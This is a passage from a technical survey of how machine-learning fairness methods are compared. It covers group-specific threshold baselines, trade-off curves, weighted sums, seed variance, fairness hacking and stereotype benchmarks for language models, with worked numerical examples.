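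Comparisons between a new method and group-specific thresholds can be misleading for two reasons. The first is using different base models. If the new method uses a strong learner and the threshold method uses a weak one, the learner's accuracy gets attributed to the new method. The second is comparing different levels of strictness. Developers usually apply group-specific thresholds until the error rates are exactly equal, whereas most other methods only bring them closer together, which reduces accuracy less.

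This invented comparison contains both errors. A researcher presents a fair training method built on boosted trees. The method is 82% accurate with a 5-point gap, and the researcher compares it with logistic regression plus thresholds that close the gap completely.

| | No limit on the gap | Gap of 5 points | Gap of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with thresholds | 80.0% | 79.2% | 78.0% |
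| Boosted trees with thresholds | 84.0% | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Fair training on boosted trees | 83.5% | 82.0% | not reached |

The published comparison would put the new method at 82% accuracy and the threshold method at 78%, a four-point lead. Allowing the threshold method's logistic regression the same 5-point fairness gap as the new method reduces that lead by 1.2 points. Switching the threshold method to boosted trees, which the new method also uses, reduces it by another 3.4 points, leaving the new method 0.6 points less accurate.

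The 83.5% comes from what Cruz and Hardt call unprocessing. They take a model already constrained by a fairness method, keep its scores, and choose new group-specific cut-offs that maximize accuracy with no fairness limit. This shows how accurate the model's scores could be without the constraint, so evaluators can compare models built with different learners.

The reverse step, post-processing, chooses the cut-offs that maximize accuracy while keeping the groups' error rates within a limit $r$ of each other:

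$$\max_g TPR_g - \min_g TPR_g \le r \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_g FPR_g - \min_g FPR_g \le r .$$

Here $TPR_g$ and $FPR_g$ are the true and false positive rates of group $g$. With $r = 0$ this is equalized odds, and with no limit it is unprocessing. Cruz and Hardt solve the problem for any $r$ with a linear program and published the code, because common software packages offered only the exact version.

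They then ran the comparison on a large scale:

1. They combined four ordinary learners with five fairness methods, which gave 20 types of model, including the four learners on their own.
2. On each dataset, they trained 50 versions of each type with randomly chosen settings, 1,000 models in all.
3. They unprocessed every model on validation data and picked the single most accurate one.
4. They applied thresholds to that one model for every limit from zero up to its own unconstrained gap, in steps of one percentage point.
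5. They compared the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on separate test data.

The main experiments used five prediction tasks from US census surveys, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million people each and four racial groups. Smaller variants and a health survey brought the total to 11 experiments and 11,000 models. In every experiment, the curve from the single model matched or beat all the others, within a 95% margin of error. The margins were narrow on the census data, where each test set had more than 100,000 people.

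Fairness training did help on three of the five census tasks, where the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method rather than ordinary training. Those methods had produced better scores, perhaps because some use far more computation; one took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary learner.

Theory supports this result. Hardt and colleagues proved that if a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions, applying thresholds to them is close to the best way to equalize error rates. Boosted trees probably come close on census tables. There are known counterexamples, and Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, where models generalize differently across groups. They also used race as the only protected attribute, so their experiments do not show how well thresholds work on several attributes at once.

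### Fitting the thresholds

The reference works only if the evaluator builds it carefully. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) used a common threshold tool to equalize selection rates in eight evaluations in lending, justice, health, education and other areas, with two or three models in each. The tool narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it was originally above 20 points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it was below 5.

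The five failures among the large gaps disappeared when Narla changed the evaluation. Tiny groups caused four of them. The COMPAS test data, for example, contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, whose selection rates determined the gap. The fifth occurred because the tool chose its thresholds on the records used to train the model. A random forest fits its training records almost perfectly, so thresholds chosen on them do not carry over to new people. Choosing thresholds this way also explains a failure in the health survey, where the original gap was about 9 points.

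| | Gap as first measured | What Narla changed | Gap after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 54.5 → 71.4 | Left out groups under 30 people | 38.5 → 18.7 |
| Census income, boosted trees | 30.2 → 37.3 | Left out groups under 30 people | 30.2 → 7.8 |
| Student grades, random forest | 23.5 → 36.3 | Chose thresholds on held-out data | 23.5 → 0.7 |
| Health survey, random forest | 8.9 → 25.3 | Chose thresholds on held-out data | 8.6 → 3.7 |

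Held-out data did not help logistic regression or boosted trees on the last two datasets. The gap narrowed less than before, probably in part because less data was left for training.

The evidence that thresholds harm models that are already nearly fair is weak. All four of those cases come from two lending datasets, and the tool also changed what the models were optimized for. The original models used the standard cut-off, while the tool maximized balanced accuracy, which makes a model flag many more people when the outcome is rare. On the agricultural loans, boosted trees predicted default for about 2% of businesses before the change and 16% to 19% after it, while the actual default rate was 5%. The gap grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points, but a model that flags only 2% of people has little room for a gap.

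The accuracy losses have the same flaw. On law school data, the gap shrank by about 97% for each of three models, while accuracy fell by 15.9 points for boosted trees, 14.8 for logistic regression and 1.0 for the random forest. Some of that loss comes from the switch to balanced accuracy and would occur without any fairness limit. Narla acknowledges that separating the effect of the switch from that of the fairness limit would require a model with thresholds chosen for the same objective without the limit, which unprocessing provides.

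A method can also reach parity by treating every group worse. On consumer loans, boosted trees flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. The thresholds cut this ratio to 0.97 but raised the share flagged from under 4% to about 40% in every quarter, which is twice the actual default rate.

### What the threshold reference cannot do

Group-specific thresholds require the protected attribute for every decision, not just during training. Defrance and colleagues point out that this raises privacy concerns and is often infeasible. It may also be unlawful, as in US lending. A method that uses the attribute only in training might fall below the threshold curve but still be the best one a lender can legally use. A comparison should state which methods need the attribute at decision time, and compare the others with each other as well as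 with the curve.

The reference is harder to build when there are several attributes. Separate cut-offs for men and women can close the sex gap, but they don't control the race gap. To control both, the lender needs a cut-off for every subgroup, which means four with two binary attributes and 1,024 with ten. These cut-offs are unreliable for small subgroups. If the lender picks a cut-off that approves 40% of a subgroup's 30 validation applicants, the approval rate among new applicants from that subgroup will typically differ from 40% by about 9 percentage points.

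Equalizing all the subgroups is also a stricter goal than closing the gap on each attribute, so it usually lowers accuracy more. A method that targets only the per-attribute gaps could therefore look better than the threshold reference on those gaps, because it solves an easier problem. To compare both on the same goal, the linear program can limit the sex and race gaps separately while still choosing a cut-off for each subgroup.

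### The best performance under a fixed limit

Someone choosing a method often knows the largest acceptable gap. For each limit, they can compare the most accurate version of each method that stays within it. ABCFair, a benchmark of ten methods, uses this rule. Four of the methods change the data, five change the training, and one, by Cruz and Hardt, sets group-specific thresholds. Defrance and colleagues, who created the benchmark, ran each method at a range of strengths and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

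The best-performing method depended on whether the evaluation used yes-or-no decisions or the underlying scores between 0 and 1. The figures below are for statistical parity on the health-coverage task. A limit of 0.30 means that, on every attribute, each group's rate must be within 30% of the overall rate.

| | Accuracy of decisions, limit 0.30 | AUROC of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Group-specific thresholds | 78.3% | 68% to 70% |
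| Exponentiated gradient | 72.3% | 65% to 71% |
| Penalty on the gap during training (KL version) | limit not met | 81.2% |

When the methods were compared on their decisions, only two of the ten met the limit. Thresholds were far more accurate than exponentiated gradient, which trains a series of ordinary models on reweighted data. When the methods were compared on their scores, one that adds a penalty for unfairness during training kept the untreated model's AUROC of 81.2% at every limit tested. Thresholds lost more than 11 points of AUROC because they produce decisions, which don't rank the people who are approved. A bank that automates its decisions would therefore choose thresholds, while one whose loan officers look at the score would choose the penalty.

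The missing figure in the table also matters, because the methods that change the data often failed to reach the strictest limits at any strength. Averaging over only the limits a method meets would make the method look better than it is, so a benchmark should count and report the failures.

When curves cross, the limit decides the winner, so a paper should set its limits before seeing the results, or report several.

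A method that meets a fairness limit may still exceed another limit, such as the number of people staff can help. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods that adjust a trained model's outputs, using the records of 168,550 students at a Canadian college. The model predicts which students will complete their program, and advisers contact those predicted not to. One method set a separate cut-off for each group so that about half of each would be predicted to succeed. Across three age groups, the gap in predicted success rates fell from 13 percentage points to 2. But the share of students flagged for help rose to about half, while advisers could handle only 8% to 25%. The share of successful students under 25 whom the model correctly predicted to succeed also fell, from 94% to 63%.

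That failure has more to do with the 50% target the researchers chose than with group-specific cut-offs. A target near the model's original overall rate would have flagged about as many students as before. A fair comparison between methods in this setting would hold constant both the number of students flagged and the gap.

Two of the other methods widened the residency gap. The study's implementations of both treated the smaller group as disadvantaged, so they favoured international students, whom the model already predicted to succeed more often (92% against 76% of domestic students). One cut the predicted success rate for domestic students to 71% and left the international rate at 92%, and the other raised the international rate to 96%. These results come from a replica of the college's system, and all six methods handled one attribute at a time.

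### Weighted sums

A weighted sum turns fairness and accuracy into one number, which makes any set of methods easy to rank. With a weight $w$ on fairness, the score is

$$S = (1-w) \times \text{accuracy} - w \times \text{gap}.$$

One way to combine the two measures is to score each method as $(1-w) \times \text{accuracy} - w \times \text{gap}$, where the gap is the difference in selection rates between groups. If method P has 84% accuracy and a 12-point gap, and method Q has 80% accuracy and a 6-point gap, P scores higher when $w$ is below 0.4 and Q scores higher when it is above. Someone who wants Q to win can therefore set $w$ to 0.5 without changing either method. The scale of the fairness metric matters as much as its weight, because replacing the gap in selection rates with a gap in true positive rates that is half as large has the same effect as halving the weight relative to accuracy.

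Weighted sums also rule out some reasonable compromises. Suppose a method R reaches 81.5% accuracy with a 9-point gap. Neither P nor Q dominates it, and it is the best of the three for a lender that limits the gap to 10 points. But R never has the highest weighted sum. At $w = 0.4$, P and Q both score 45.6 and R scores 45.3. At any other weight, either P or Q leads R by more. A weighted sum can select only models on the outer edge of the trade-off curve, never one where the curve dents inward.

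When there are several attributes, a weighted sum needs a weight for each gap, and the final number doesn't show which gap a method closed. A weighted sum is therefore useful when a decision-maker can state the weights in advance and justify them, for instance because the consequences of errors are known. Otherwise, it is better to leave the weights open. *FairRF* does this in training by searching for models that do well on fairness and on predictive performance, so that users can prioritize either one.

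Giving fairness more weight may also fail to make a method fairer. One of the six methods in the student study chooses a single cut-off for everyone by maximizing a weighted sum of fairness and accuracy. McConvey and colleagues tried fairness weights of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the original, and at weights of 0.7 and above the chosen cut-off returned to about 0.5, where it had started. Putting more weight on fairness did not help because one shared cut-off can do little about differences between groups.

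**Averages over all settings.** Jones, Hickey and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms*, wanted a single number that did not require a choice of cut-off or strength. Their "fair efficiency" averages a performance measure over all cut-offs and all strengths, does the same for a fairness measure, and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages:

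$$\Theta = \frac{2 K_p K_f}{K_p + K_f},$$

where $K_p$ is the average performance and $K_f$ the average fairness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with 0.80 and 0.90 scores 0.85. The harmonic mean punishes a method that is very fair but useless, or very accurate but unfair.

The formula still weights performance and fairness, but less visibly. It treats a performance of 0.80 and a fairness of 0.80 as equally good, although 0.80 could be a strong result for accuracy and a 20-point gap for fairness. The average also includes cut-offs that nobody would use. Near 0 or 1, the model approves or refuses almost everyone, so the gap in true positive rates is close to zero for any method. A lender that plans to approve 45% of applicants would learn more from the results around that approval rate.

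### When the labels are biased

All of these comparisons measure accuracy against recorded labels, which may be biased when they record past human decisions. Suppose a lender has 200 male and 200 female applicants, and half of each group would repay. Loan officers marked only 70 of the 100 women who would repay as good risks, and the researcher has only the officers' labels.

| | Accuracy on officers' labels | Accuracy on actual repayment | Gap in selection rate |
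|---|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the officers | 100% | 92.5% | 15 |
| Model that approves everyone who would repay | 92.5% | 100% | 0 |

The fairer model appears 7.5 points less accurate when scored against the officers' labels, but it is more accurate when scored against what people actually did.

Defrance and colleagues looked for this effect in a dataset of 856 students that contains both people's guesses of how well each student would do at school and the actual results. They trained the methods on the guesses and tested them on both. Fairer models were less accurate on the guesses, as usual, but more accurate on the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse than the others on the actual results.

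This is an important warning about every ranking based on biased labels, but the evidence is limited to one small dataset and five random splits, and the actual results may also be biased. The evidence also does not show that fairness always improves accuracy on better labels. In the lender example, the correction happens to undo exactly the officers' error. If repayment rates really differed between men and women, closing the gap in selection rates would create new mistakes.

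Few datasets have two sets of labels. An evaluator can simulate one by taking fairly reliable labels, changing a known share of them for one group in the training data, and testing on the original labels. The result depends on how closely the changes resemble real bias, so the evaluator should try several patterns of change, including one that affects only one subgroup.

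## Tuning, random seeds and choice of datasets

A method's rank also depends on how the researcher ran the experiment. Suppose a lender accepts a gap of up to 10 points. A researcher trains neural networks with methods P and Q at two learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the model. The table shows each method's best accuracy within the limit.

| | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.001 |
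|---|---|---|
| Method P | 83% | 82% |
| Method Q | 81% | 83.5% |

Method P beats method Q by 2 points at one learning rate, and Q beats P by 1.5 points at another. If the researcher tunes each method separately, Q wins by half a point. Using one learning rate for both methods favours whichever happens to suit that rate.

### The same settings for every method

Before 2023, papers prepared and split the same data in different ways, and their reported accuracies on Adult differed by as much as 17 percentage points. To make results comparable, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) built *FFB*, a benchmark that evaluates every method in the same way. They compared seven methods that change the training process, using 45,079 runs on 14 datasets. Most of the datasets have two protected attributes, such as sex and race, with two groups each. The benchmark scores fairness for each attribute separately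 and has no overall fairness score.

They concluded that a method called HSIC (Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion) had the best overall trade-off between fairness and performance, although it did less well on images. HSIC adds a penalty when predictions depend on the protected attribute. It estimates this dependence by comparing pairs of people in each training batch to see whether those from the same group tend to get similar predictions.

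Han and colleagues varied the strength of each method but kept the other training settings fixed. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reran the same seven methods on seven of the tabular datasets, using seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and network architecture. On Adult, HSIC did best under the original settings, but two other methods matched or beat it under other settings. With a very large batch and a high learning rate, most of the previously strong methods failed to train, while two that had looked mediocre gave good fairness scores.

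HSIC also did not clearly outperform the other methods on COMPAS and German Credit (1,000 loan applicants), the two smallest datasets. Ganesh and colleagues attribute this to the small batches used there, which give HSIC few pairs to compare. That is plausible, but they did not isolate the effect of batch size from other differences between the datasets.

When they kept only each method's best models across all settings, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were on German Credit. This is good evidence that FFB's winner depended on its settings, but weaker evidence that the methods are equally good, because the paper describes no separate validation data and some of the best models may have been selected by luck. Real differences between methods are also hard to detect on a dataset as small as German Credit.

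### Tuning each method separately

In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) tuned every method independently on every dataset. Their benchmark, NH-Fair, tests 13 methods on seven image datasets, six of which have a demographic attribute such as sex or skin type. They searched over optimizers (the algorithms that update a model's weights), learning rates and each method's own settings. The search took more than 10,000 GPU hours.

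For ordinary models, the optimizer, its learning rate and whether training started from pretrained weights mattered most. Batch size, weight decay and network depth mattered less, but batch size can still matter for a method such as HSIC, which computes its penalty from the batch.

A well-tuned model trained without a fairness objective matched or beat most of the specialized methods, and no method was best on all the datasets. Tan and colleagues still used group labels to choose the model, picking the one closest to the best accuracy observed for each group. A developer who tunes only for overall accuracy may get a less fair baseline.

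The main exception was RandAugment, which applies random distortions to the training images and was not designed for fairness. It improved overall performance on all seven datasets and results for the worst-performing group on six. But the gap between groups clearly narrowed on only two datasets and clearly widened on three. Ranking methods by gap alone would have counted the wider gaps against RandAugment.

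### Variation between runs

Training the same method twice with the same settings usually gives two different models. The random seed can determine the starting weights and the order of the training examples. A new data split also changes who is in the training and test sets. Ganesh and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison by Friedler and others as evidence that the choice of split alone can meaningfully change group fairness.

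Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how much individual predictions vary. They resampled the training data 101 times, trained a model on each sample and repeated this for 10 splits. Their measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two of the models agree about a person. If $B_1$ of $B$ models predict one label and $B_0$ predict the other, it is

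$$1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)} .$$

With 100 models, a 90–10 vote scores 0.82 and a 50–50 vote scores 0.495. For random forests on COMPAS, about half of the defendants scored below 0.7, and nearly a quarter scored about 0.5, so the models split almost evenly on that quarter.

Cooper and colleagues then combined the models' predictions by vote and withheld a prediction when the models disagreed too much. The groups' error rates were nearly equal on almost every dataset, without any mitigation method. They conclude that much of the unfairness reported on these benchmarks comes from variation between models.

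That conclusion needs qualifying. With one version of the procedure, random forests would make no prediction for almost half of the people in COMPAS, so the scores would leave out the hardest cases. When preparing the data, Cooper and colleagues also merged all defendants who were not white into one group, which can hide a gap. Han and colleagues averaged 10 runs on COMPAS and still found a 20-point gap in true positive rates between two racial groups, so averaging does not always remove the gap.

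Random seeds can affect fairness results more than the design choice under study. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained a speech recognizer with different seeds and different levels of audio compression. In a grid of three seeds and three compression levels, the seed explained 85.3% of the variation in the error gap between ethnic groups, and compression explained 8.3%. For the gaps by gender and age, however, compression explained about 90% of the variation.

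Overall accuracy did not show how much the error rate for one group depended on the random seed. Across six seeds, the error rate on speech similar to the training data varied by only 0.04 points, while the rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68. The usual confidence interval from a single run, which covers only sampling error in the test set, was 1.76 points wide. Training on about twice as much data reduced the seed's effect but did not eliminate it.

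Some methods' results barely vary across random seeds. McConvey and colleagues reran one of their output adjustments for student predictions with 20 seeds. The adjustment changed the same number of predictions every time for gender and residency, and either 86 or 87 for age. However, the seeds affected only the fitting of a logistic regression, and the data split stayed the same.

### How many runs to report

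The number of runs depends on how much the score varies and how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gap between runs and $d$ is the true difference between two methods, each method needs about

$$n = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The table applies this to ordinary models in FFB, for a difference of 3 points in the selection-rate gap. The standard deviations come from 10 runs with different seeds and splits.

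| Dataset and attribute | People | Average gap | Standard deviation | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income survey, race | 195,665 | 9.8 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Adult, sex | 45,222 | 16.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| COMPAS, race | 6,172 | 16.8 | 3.5 | 22 |
| Bank marketing, age | 41,188 | 10.9 | 4.3 | 32 |
| German Credit, age | 1,000 | 12.2 | 6.0 | 64 |

The bank dataset is almost as large as Adult, but its smaller age group has only about 1,100 people, which probably explains why its gap varies so much. The table is a rough guide because 10 runs give an imprecise standard deviation. Even where the formula gives 1, a researcher needs several runs to measure how much the results vary. A mitigation method may also vary more than an ordinary model, and the amount differs between methods (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness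 Metrics*, 2021).

Many papers use five runs, which on COMPAS is enough to reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. Many reported improvements are smaller than that. A sensible approach is to start with about 10 runs, measure the variation and add more if the formula requires them. Using the same splits for every method also helps.

A paper should report the standard deviation as well as the average. A lender will deploy a single model, and a method with an average gap of 6 points and a standard deviation of 5 will often produce a model with a gap above 10.

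### Why the best run is not a result

If a method's gap averages 10 points, with a standard deviation of 3 between runs, the best of five runs will have a gap of about 6.5 points on average, and the best of 50 about 3.3. If a researcher tries 50 settings of a new method and five of an existing one, the new method will seem about 3 points fairer even if the two are identical and the settings make no difference.

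Choosing the best value separately for each metric makes this worse. Reddy and colleagues averaged each setting over three seeds, then reported the best test-set value of each metric, so the accuracy and the fairness score in one row could come from different models. They disclosed this, and their choice suited their purpose of showing that bias remains even in the best case, but the table would be a poor basis for ranking methods.

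The usual remedy is to train on one part of the data, choose settings on a second (the validation data) and report results on a third (the test data). The chosen setting's validation score is still too optimistic, but its test score is not, as long as the test data played no part in the choice.

NH-Fair shows how much results can change between validation and test data. Tan and colleagues recorded whether the chosen model was better than the ordinary one for both groups, better for only one or worse for both. RandAugment stayed in the same category on validation and test data for all seven datasets, but the other 12 methods did so in only half of the cases. DFR was better for both groups on all seven datasets in validation but on only two in the test. It refits the last layer of a model on held-out data, so it may have used the validation data for training as well as selection.

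### Choosing among dozens of scores

An evaluation with three attributes and three metrics, such as selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate, has nine sets of group rates. There are at least four ways to summarize each set: the largest difference, the ratio of lowest to highest, and the largest or average distance from the overall rate. That gives 36 scores, not counting any global score. If a method had no effect and the scores were independent, testing all 36 at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 84% of the time. The real figure is lower because the scores are correlated, but a researcher who reports only the best one can make a useless method look good.

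In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) distinguish two forms of fairness hacking. Intra-metric hacking is adding or removing protected attributes while keeping the same metric, and inter-metric hacking is searching for a favourable metric for a fixed set of attributes. They recommend using confidence intervals, registering the analysis plan in advance and applying the Bonferroni correction for multiple tests.

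Correcting for multiple tests can hide discrimination when the developer wants to find none. Suppose a sex gap has a p-value of 0.01, which is significant at the 5% level. If the developer also tests 19 irrelevant attributes and corrects for all 20 tests, the threshold falls to 0.25% and the sex gap is no longer significant. The correction is therefore useful only if the developer fixes the list of attributes first.

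Changing the metric is not even necessary. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, predicted public health coverage from a US census survey and measured fairness by race. They used the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, which runs from 0 to 1. They combined nine design decisions in every possible way, which gave 61,440 combinations, and evaluated each resulting model in 28 ways. The 28 ways came from three choices:

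- whether to compare all racial groups or only the majority with everyone else;
- whether to drop some groups from the test data;
- whom to test, with seven options such as everyone, only people in Los Angeles or only US citizens.

For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores differed by at least 0.9. A model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 in the main evaluation and 0, the best possible score, in another. Tiny groups probably cause much of this variation, since the smallest made up 0.01% of the data. Merging or dropping such groups is therefore an easy way to get a good score.

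Simson and colleagues ran every reasonable combination of design decisions, an approach they call a multiverse analysis. The most influential decision, which papers rarely discuss, was how to balance the training and test data, for example by outcome or by race. It explained 37.5% of the variation in fairness, and its interaction with the classification cut-off explained another 31.3%. No effect involving the type of model explained as much as 1%. Publishing the full range of scores from such an analysis shows readers whether a result depends on one convenient choice.

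### Decide before looking at the test data

A researcher can prevent most of these problems by writing down the main score and the selection rule before running the test. For the lender, the plan might be:

1. The main score is the largest selection-rate gap across sex, race and age, with the groups listed and a minimum group size of 30.
2. Each method gets the same number of settings to try, 30 for example.
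3. For each method, the researcher chooses the most accurate setting whose main score on the validation data is at most 8 points. If no setting qualifies, the method fails.
4. The researcher retrains the chosen setting on 20 splits, the same ones for every method, and reports the average and standard deviation on the test data.

Each retraining split should draw new training data, but its test set should include only people whose data was not used to choose the setting. Other scores are still worth publishing as secondary results, so that readers can check whether the main score was unusual.

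The rule for choosing which result to report must not depend on what the researcher hopes to find. Ginjala and colleagues chose their main score in advance, but planned to keep it only if seeds caused at least 1.5 times as much variation as compression. Their headline result could therefore only show that seeds caused more variation. They also published results for gender and age, which show how different the headline result would have been with another choice.

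### The standard datasets and their replacements

*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found that Adult and German Credit were still the most commonly used datasets in its field. Both have known defects, as does COMPAS:

- **Adult** uses an arbitrary income threshold, which strongly affects how accurate predictions are for some groups.
- **COMPAS** covers a single county, and its records are noisy.
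- **German Credit** contains serious coding errors and has only 1,000 people, too few to measure most gaps precisely.

Han and colleagues recommended Adult and COMPAS because models trained on them show a consistent gap, and advised against German Credit because its gap varies a lot. But a dataset with a consistent gap can still represent a real decision poorly.

Their test can also reject useful datasets. They found almost no bias in the survey data on public health coverage and marked the dataset as unsuitable. The selection-rate gaps were 2.1 points by sex and 0.5 by race. But they had divided race into only two groups, and Defrance and colleagues found large gaps on the same task with more detailed groups.

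Newer datasets are larger. The census survey tasks developed to replace Adult each include about 80,000 to 380,000 people in FFB's versions. Cooper and colleagues released software for US mortgage applications from 2007 to 2017, a more realistic lending dataset with 244,107 records for New York in 2017 alone. The groups' error rates were also nearly equal in the mortgage data they examined.

In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) built FairGround, the broadest collection, from 44 tabular datasets. Combining the datasets with their protected attributes gave 136 test cases. They ran seven mitigation methods and an ordinary model on each case with five seeds, for a total of 5,440 models. No method was consistently best, and many changed the scores by 0.01 or less. How well the other columns predicted the protected attribute strongly influenced the results of every method.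 Nearly 60% of the datasets are from the US, so the collection is still weak evidence about other countries.

### What an average over datasets hides

FFB pooled its datasets to find the best method overall, which hid HSIC's weaker results on COMPAS and German Credit. Pooling also favors methods that suit two of the data sources, because five of the 14 datasets are tasks from the same census survey and three use the same celebrity photographs.

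The scale of the scores also distorts the results. Han and colleagues expressed each result relative to the ordinary model on the same dataset, so a race gap on the health-coverage data that grows from 0.5 to 1 point counts as much as a sex gap on Adult that grows from 17 to 34 points.

An average also depends on how the researchers chose the datasets. Simson and colleagues offer small FairGround collections, chosen so that the methods' results differ as much as possible from one dataset to the next. These collections are useful for finding the conditions under which a method fails, but less suitable for estimating how well it usually works, because they leave out datasets that give similar results, even if most real applications resemble those. Researchers should therefore report the results for each dataset, including how many the method improved and where it did worst. A lender can then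 give most weight to the datasets that resemble its own applicant data.

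## Language models

A language model gets the protected attribute from words in the prompt, such as "woman" or a name that suggests a race, rather than from a column as a tabular classifier does. The output is often free text, so there may be no favourable outcome to count. Researchers therefore test models on collections of stereotypes, sorted into categories such as gender, race, religion and age, and compute a bias score for each category as the per-attribute score. The global score usually pools all the items, so larger categories count for more.

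Performance is also measured differently for language models, either as the share of the bias questions that the model answers correctly or as its score on a general benchmark. Two common benchmarks are MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GLUE, nine tasks that test how well a model understands English sentences.

### Scores on BBQ, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA) has about 58,500 multiple-choice questions in nine categories. In one, a 62-year-old and a 29-year-old have a meeting the next morning, and the question is who forgot about it. The options are the two people and "cannot be determined". Half of the questions are ambiguous like this one, and the correct answer is always the equivalent of "cannot be determined". The other half add a sentence that makes the answer clear.

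Let $n_b$ be the number of answers that match the stereotype and $n$ the number that name either person. The bias score is

$$s = 2\,\frac{n_b}{n} - 1,$$

which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as the best value. For ambiguous questions, the score is also multiplied by the share of wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions with 80 "unknowns", 15 stereotyped answers and 5 that go against the stereotype. Then $s$ is 0.5 and the ambiguous score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

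A model can have a bias score near zero on BBQ and still answer most questions wrongly. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, Llama-3-8B scored 0.01 on ambiguous questions about race and gender but answered only 24% of them correctly. It named a person in about three-quarters of its answers, although the questions didn't give enough information to choose one. Its score was near zero because these guesses went for and against the stereotype almost equally often. BBQ scores should therefore be reported with accuracy.

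**StereoSet** gives a model a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three possible continuations: a stereotype, an anti-stereotype and an unrelated sentence. The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage of examples in which the model finds at least one of the two meaningful continuations more probable than the unrelated one. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage in which it finds the stereotype more probable than the anti-stereotype. The best LMS is 100 and the best SS is 50. A combined score, ICAT, multiplies the two:

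$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(SS,\, 100 - SS)}{50}.$$

A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 has an ICAT of 72.

**CrowS-Pairs** contains 1,508 pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. Its score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence, so the best value is 50.

### How an average of 50 can hide large errors

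When a score's ideal value is in the middle of its range, opposite biases can cancel out in the average, as with the signed gaps described earlier. If the ideal is 50, two categories of equal size that score 40 and 60 average to 50, although the model is biased on both.

*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies HEIMAT, a debiasing method, to gender and race only. The table shows the CrowS-Pairs scores of CamemBERT, a French language model.

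| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 53.0 | 41.7 |
| Gender | 57.0 | 52.3 |
| Socioeconomic status | 59.7 | 54.3 |
| Nationality | 62.5 | 37.9 |
| Religion | 65.2 | 62.6 |
| Age | 53.3 | 52.2 |
| Sexual orientation | 52.8 | 48.4 |
| Physical appearance | 58.3 | 63.9 |
| Disability | 62.1 | 77.3 |
| **Overall score** | **57.4** | **50.7** |
| **Average distance from 50** | **8.2** | **9.4** |

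After debiasing, the overall score is almost perfect, but the average category is further from 50 than before. The largest distance rose from 15 points, for religion, to 27, for disability. Even race, one of the two targets, moved from 3 points above 50 to 8 points below it. The disability scores are consistent with a test set of only 66 sentence pairs, which gives each score a margin of error of 10 to 12 points, so the size of the rise to 27 points is uncertain.

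### Does debiasing one category harm the others?

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, ran the broadest test of spillover in language models. They took ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, from families such as Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, and applied four methods:

- **Logit steering** finds a direction in the model's internal activations that separates phrases such as "He is" and "She is", and removes that component in the next-to-last layer.
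- **Activation patching** does the same in the last five layers.
- **Prompt debiasing** adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes, with examples.
- **BiasEdit** trains small networks that adjust one layer's weights until the model rates the stereotype and the anti-stereotype as equally probable.

The researchers used each method to target gender, race, religion or profession, one at a time, and scored every resulting model on all four StereoSet categories, for a total of 160 debiased models and 640 evaluations. ICAT improved significantly on the targeted category in 20.6% of the 160 cases. It got significantly worse on the other categories in 31.5% of the 480 evaluations, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance.

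This is strong evidence that the methods harmed the models, but weaker evidence that they reduced one bias but increased another, because ICAT also falls when a model gets worse at language. If debiasing cuts LMS from 90 to 80 and leaves an SS of 60 unchanged, ICAT drops from 72 to 64 in every category. The averages suggest that worse language modeling explains part of the drop in ICAT. Methods aimed at profession lowered ICAT on profession by 3.2 points, and methods aimed at race lowered ICAT by 1.7 points on race and 3.2 on profession. LMS fell in seven of the ten models, with the largest drops in the smaller ones.

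Religion had both the best and the worst spillovers, which Chand and colleagues attribute partly to models entangling religion with other concepts. They also mention a simpler explanation, which is that religion has only 78 examples, compared with 976 for race. One changed answer on religion can therefore move its ICAT by about 2.5 points.

The comparison of the four methods is also flawed because it counts any fall in SS as a success, even one from 48 to 40, which moves the model further from the ideal of 50. By this measure, BiasEdit succeeded in 72.5% of runs, prompt debiasing in 45.0%, activation patching in 42.5% and logit steering in 35.0%. BiasEdit also learned from StereoSet examples, which may inflate its results on the targeted category.

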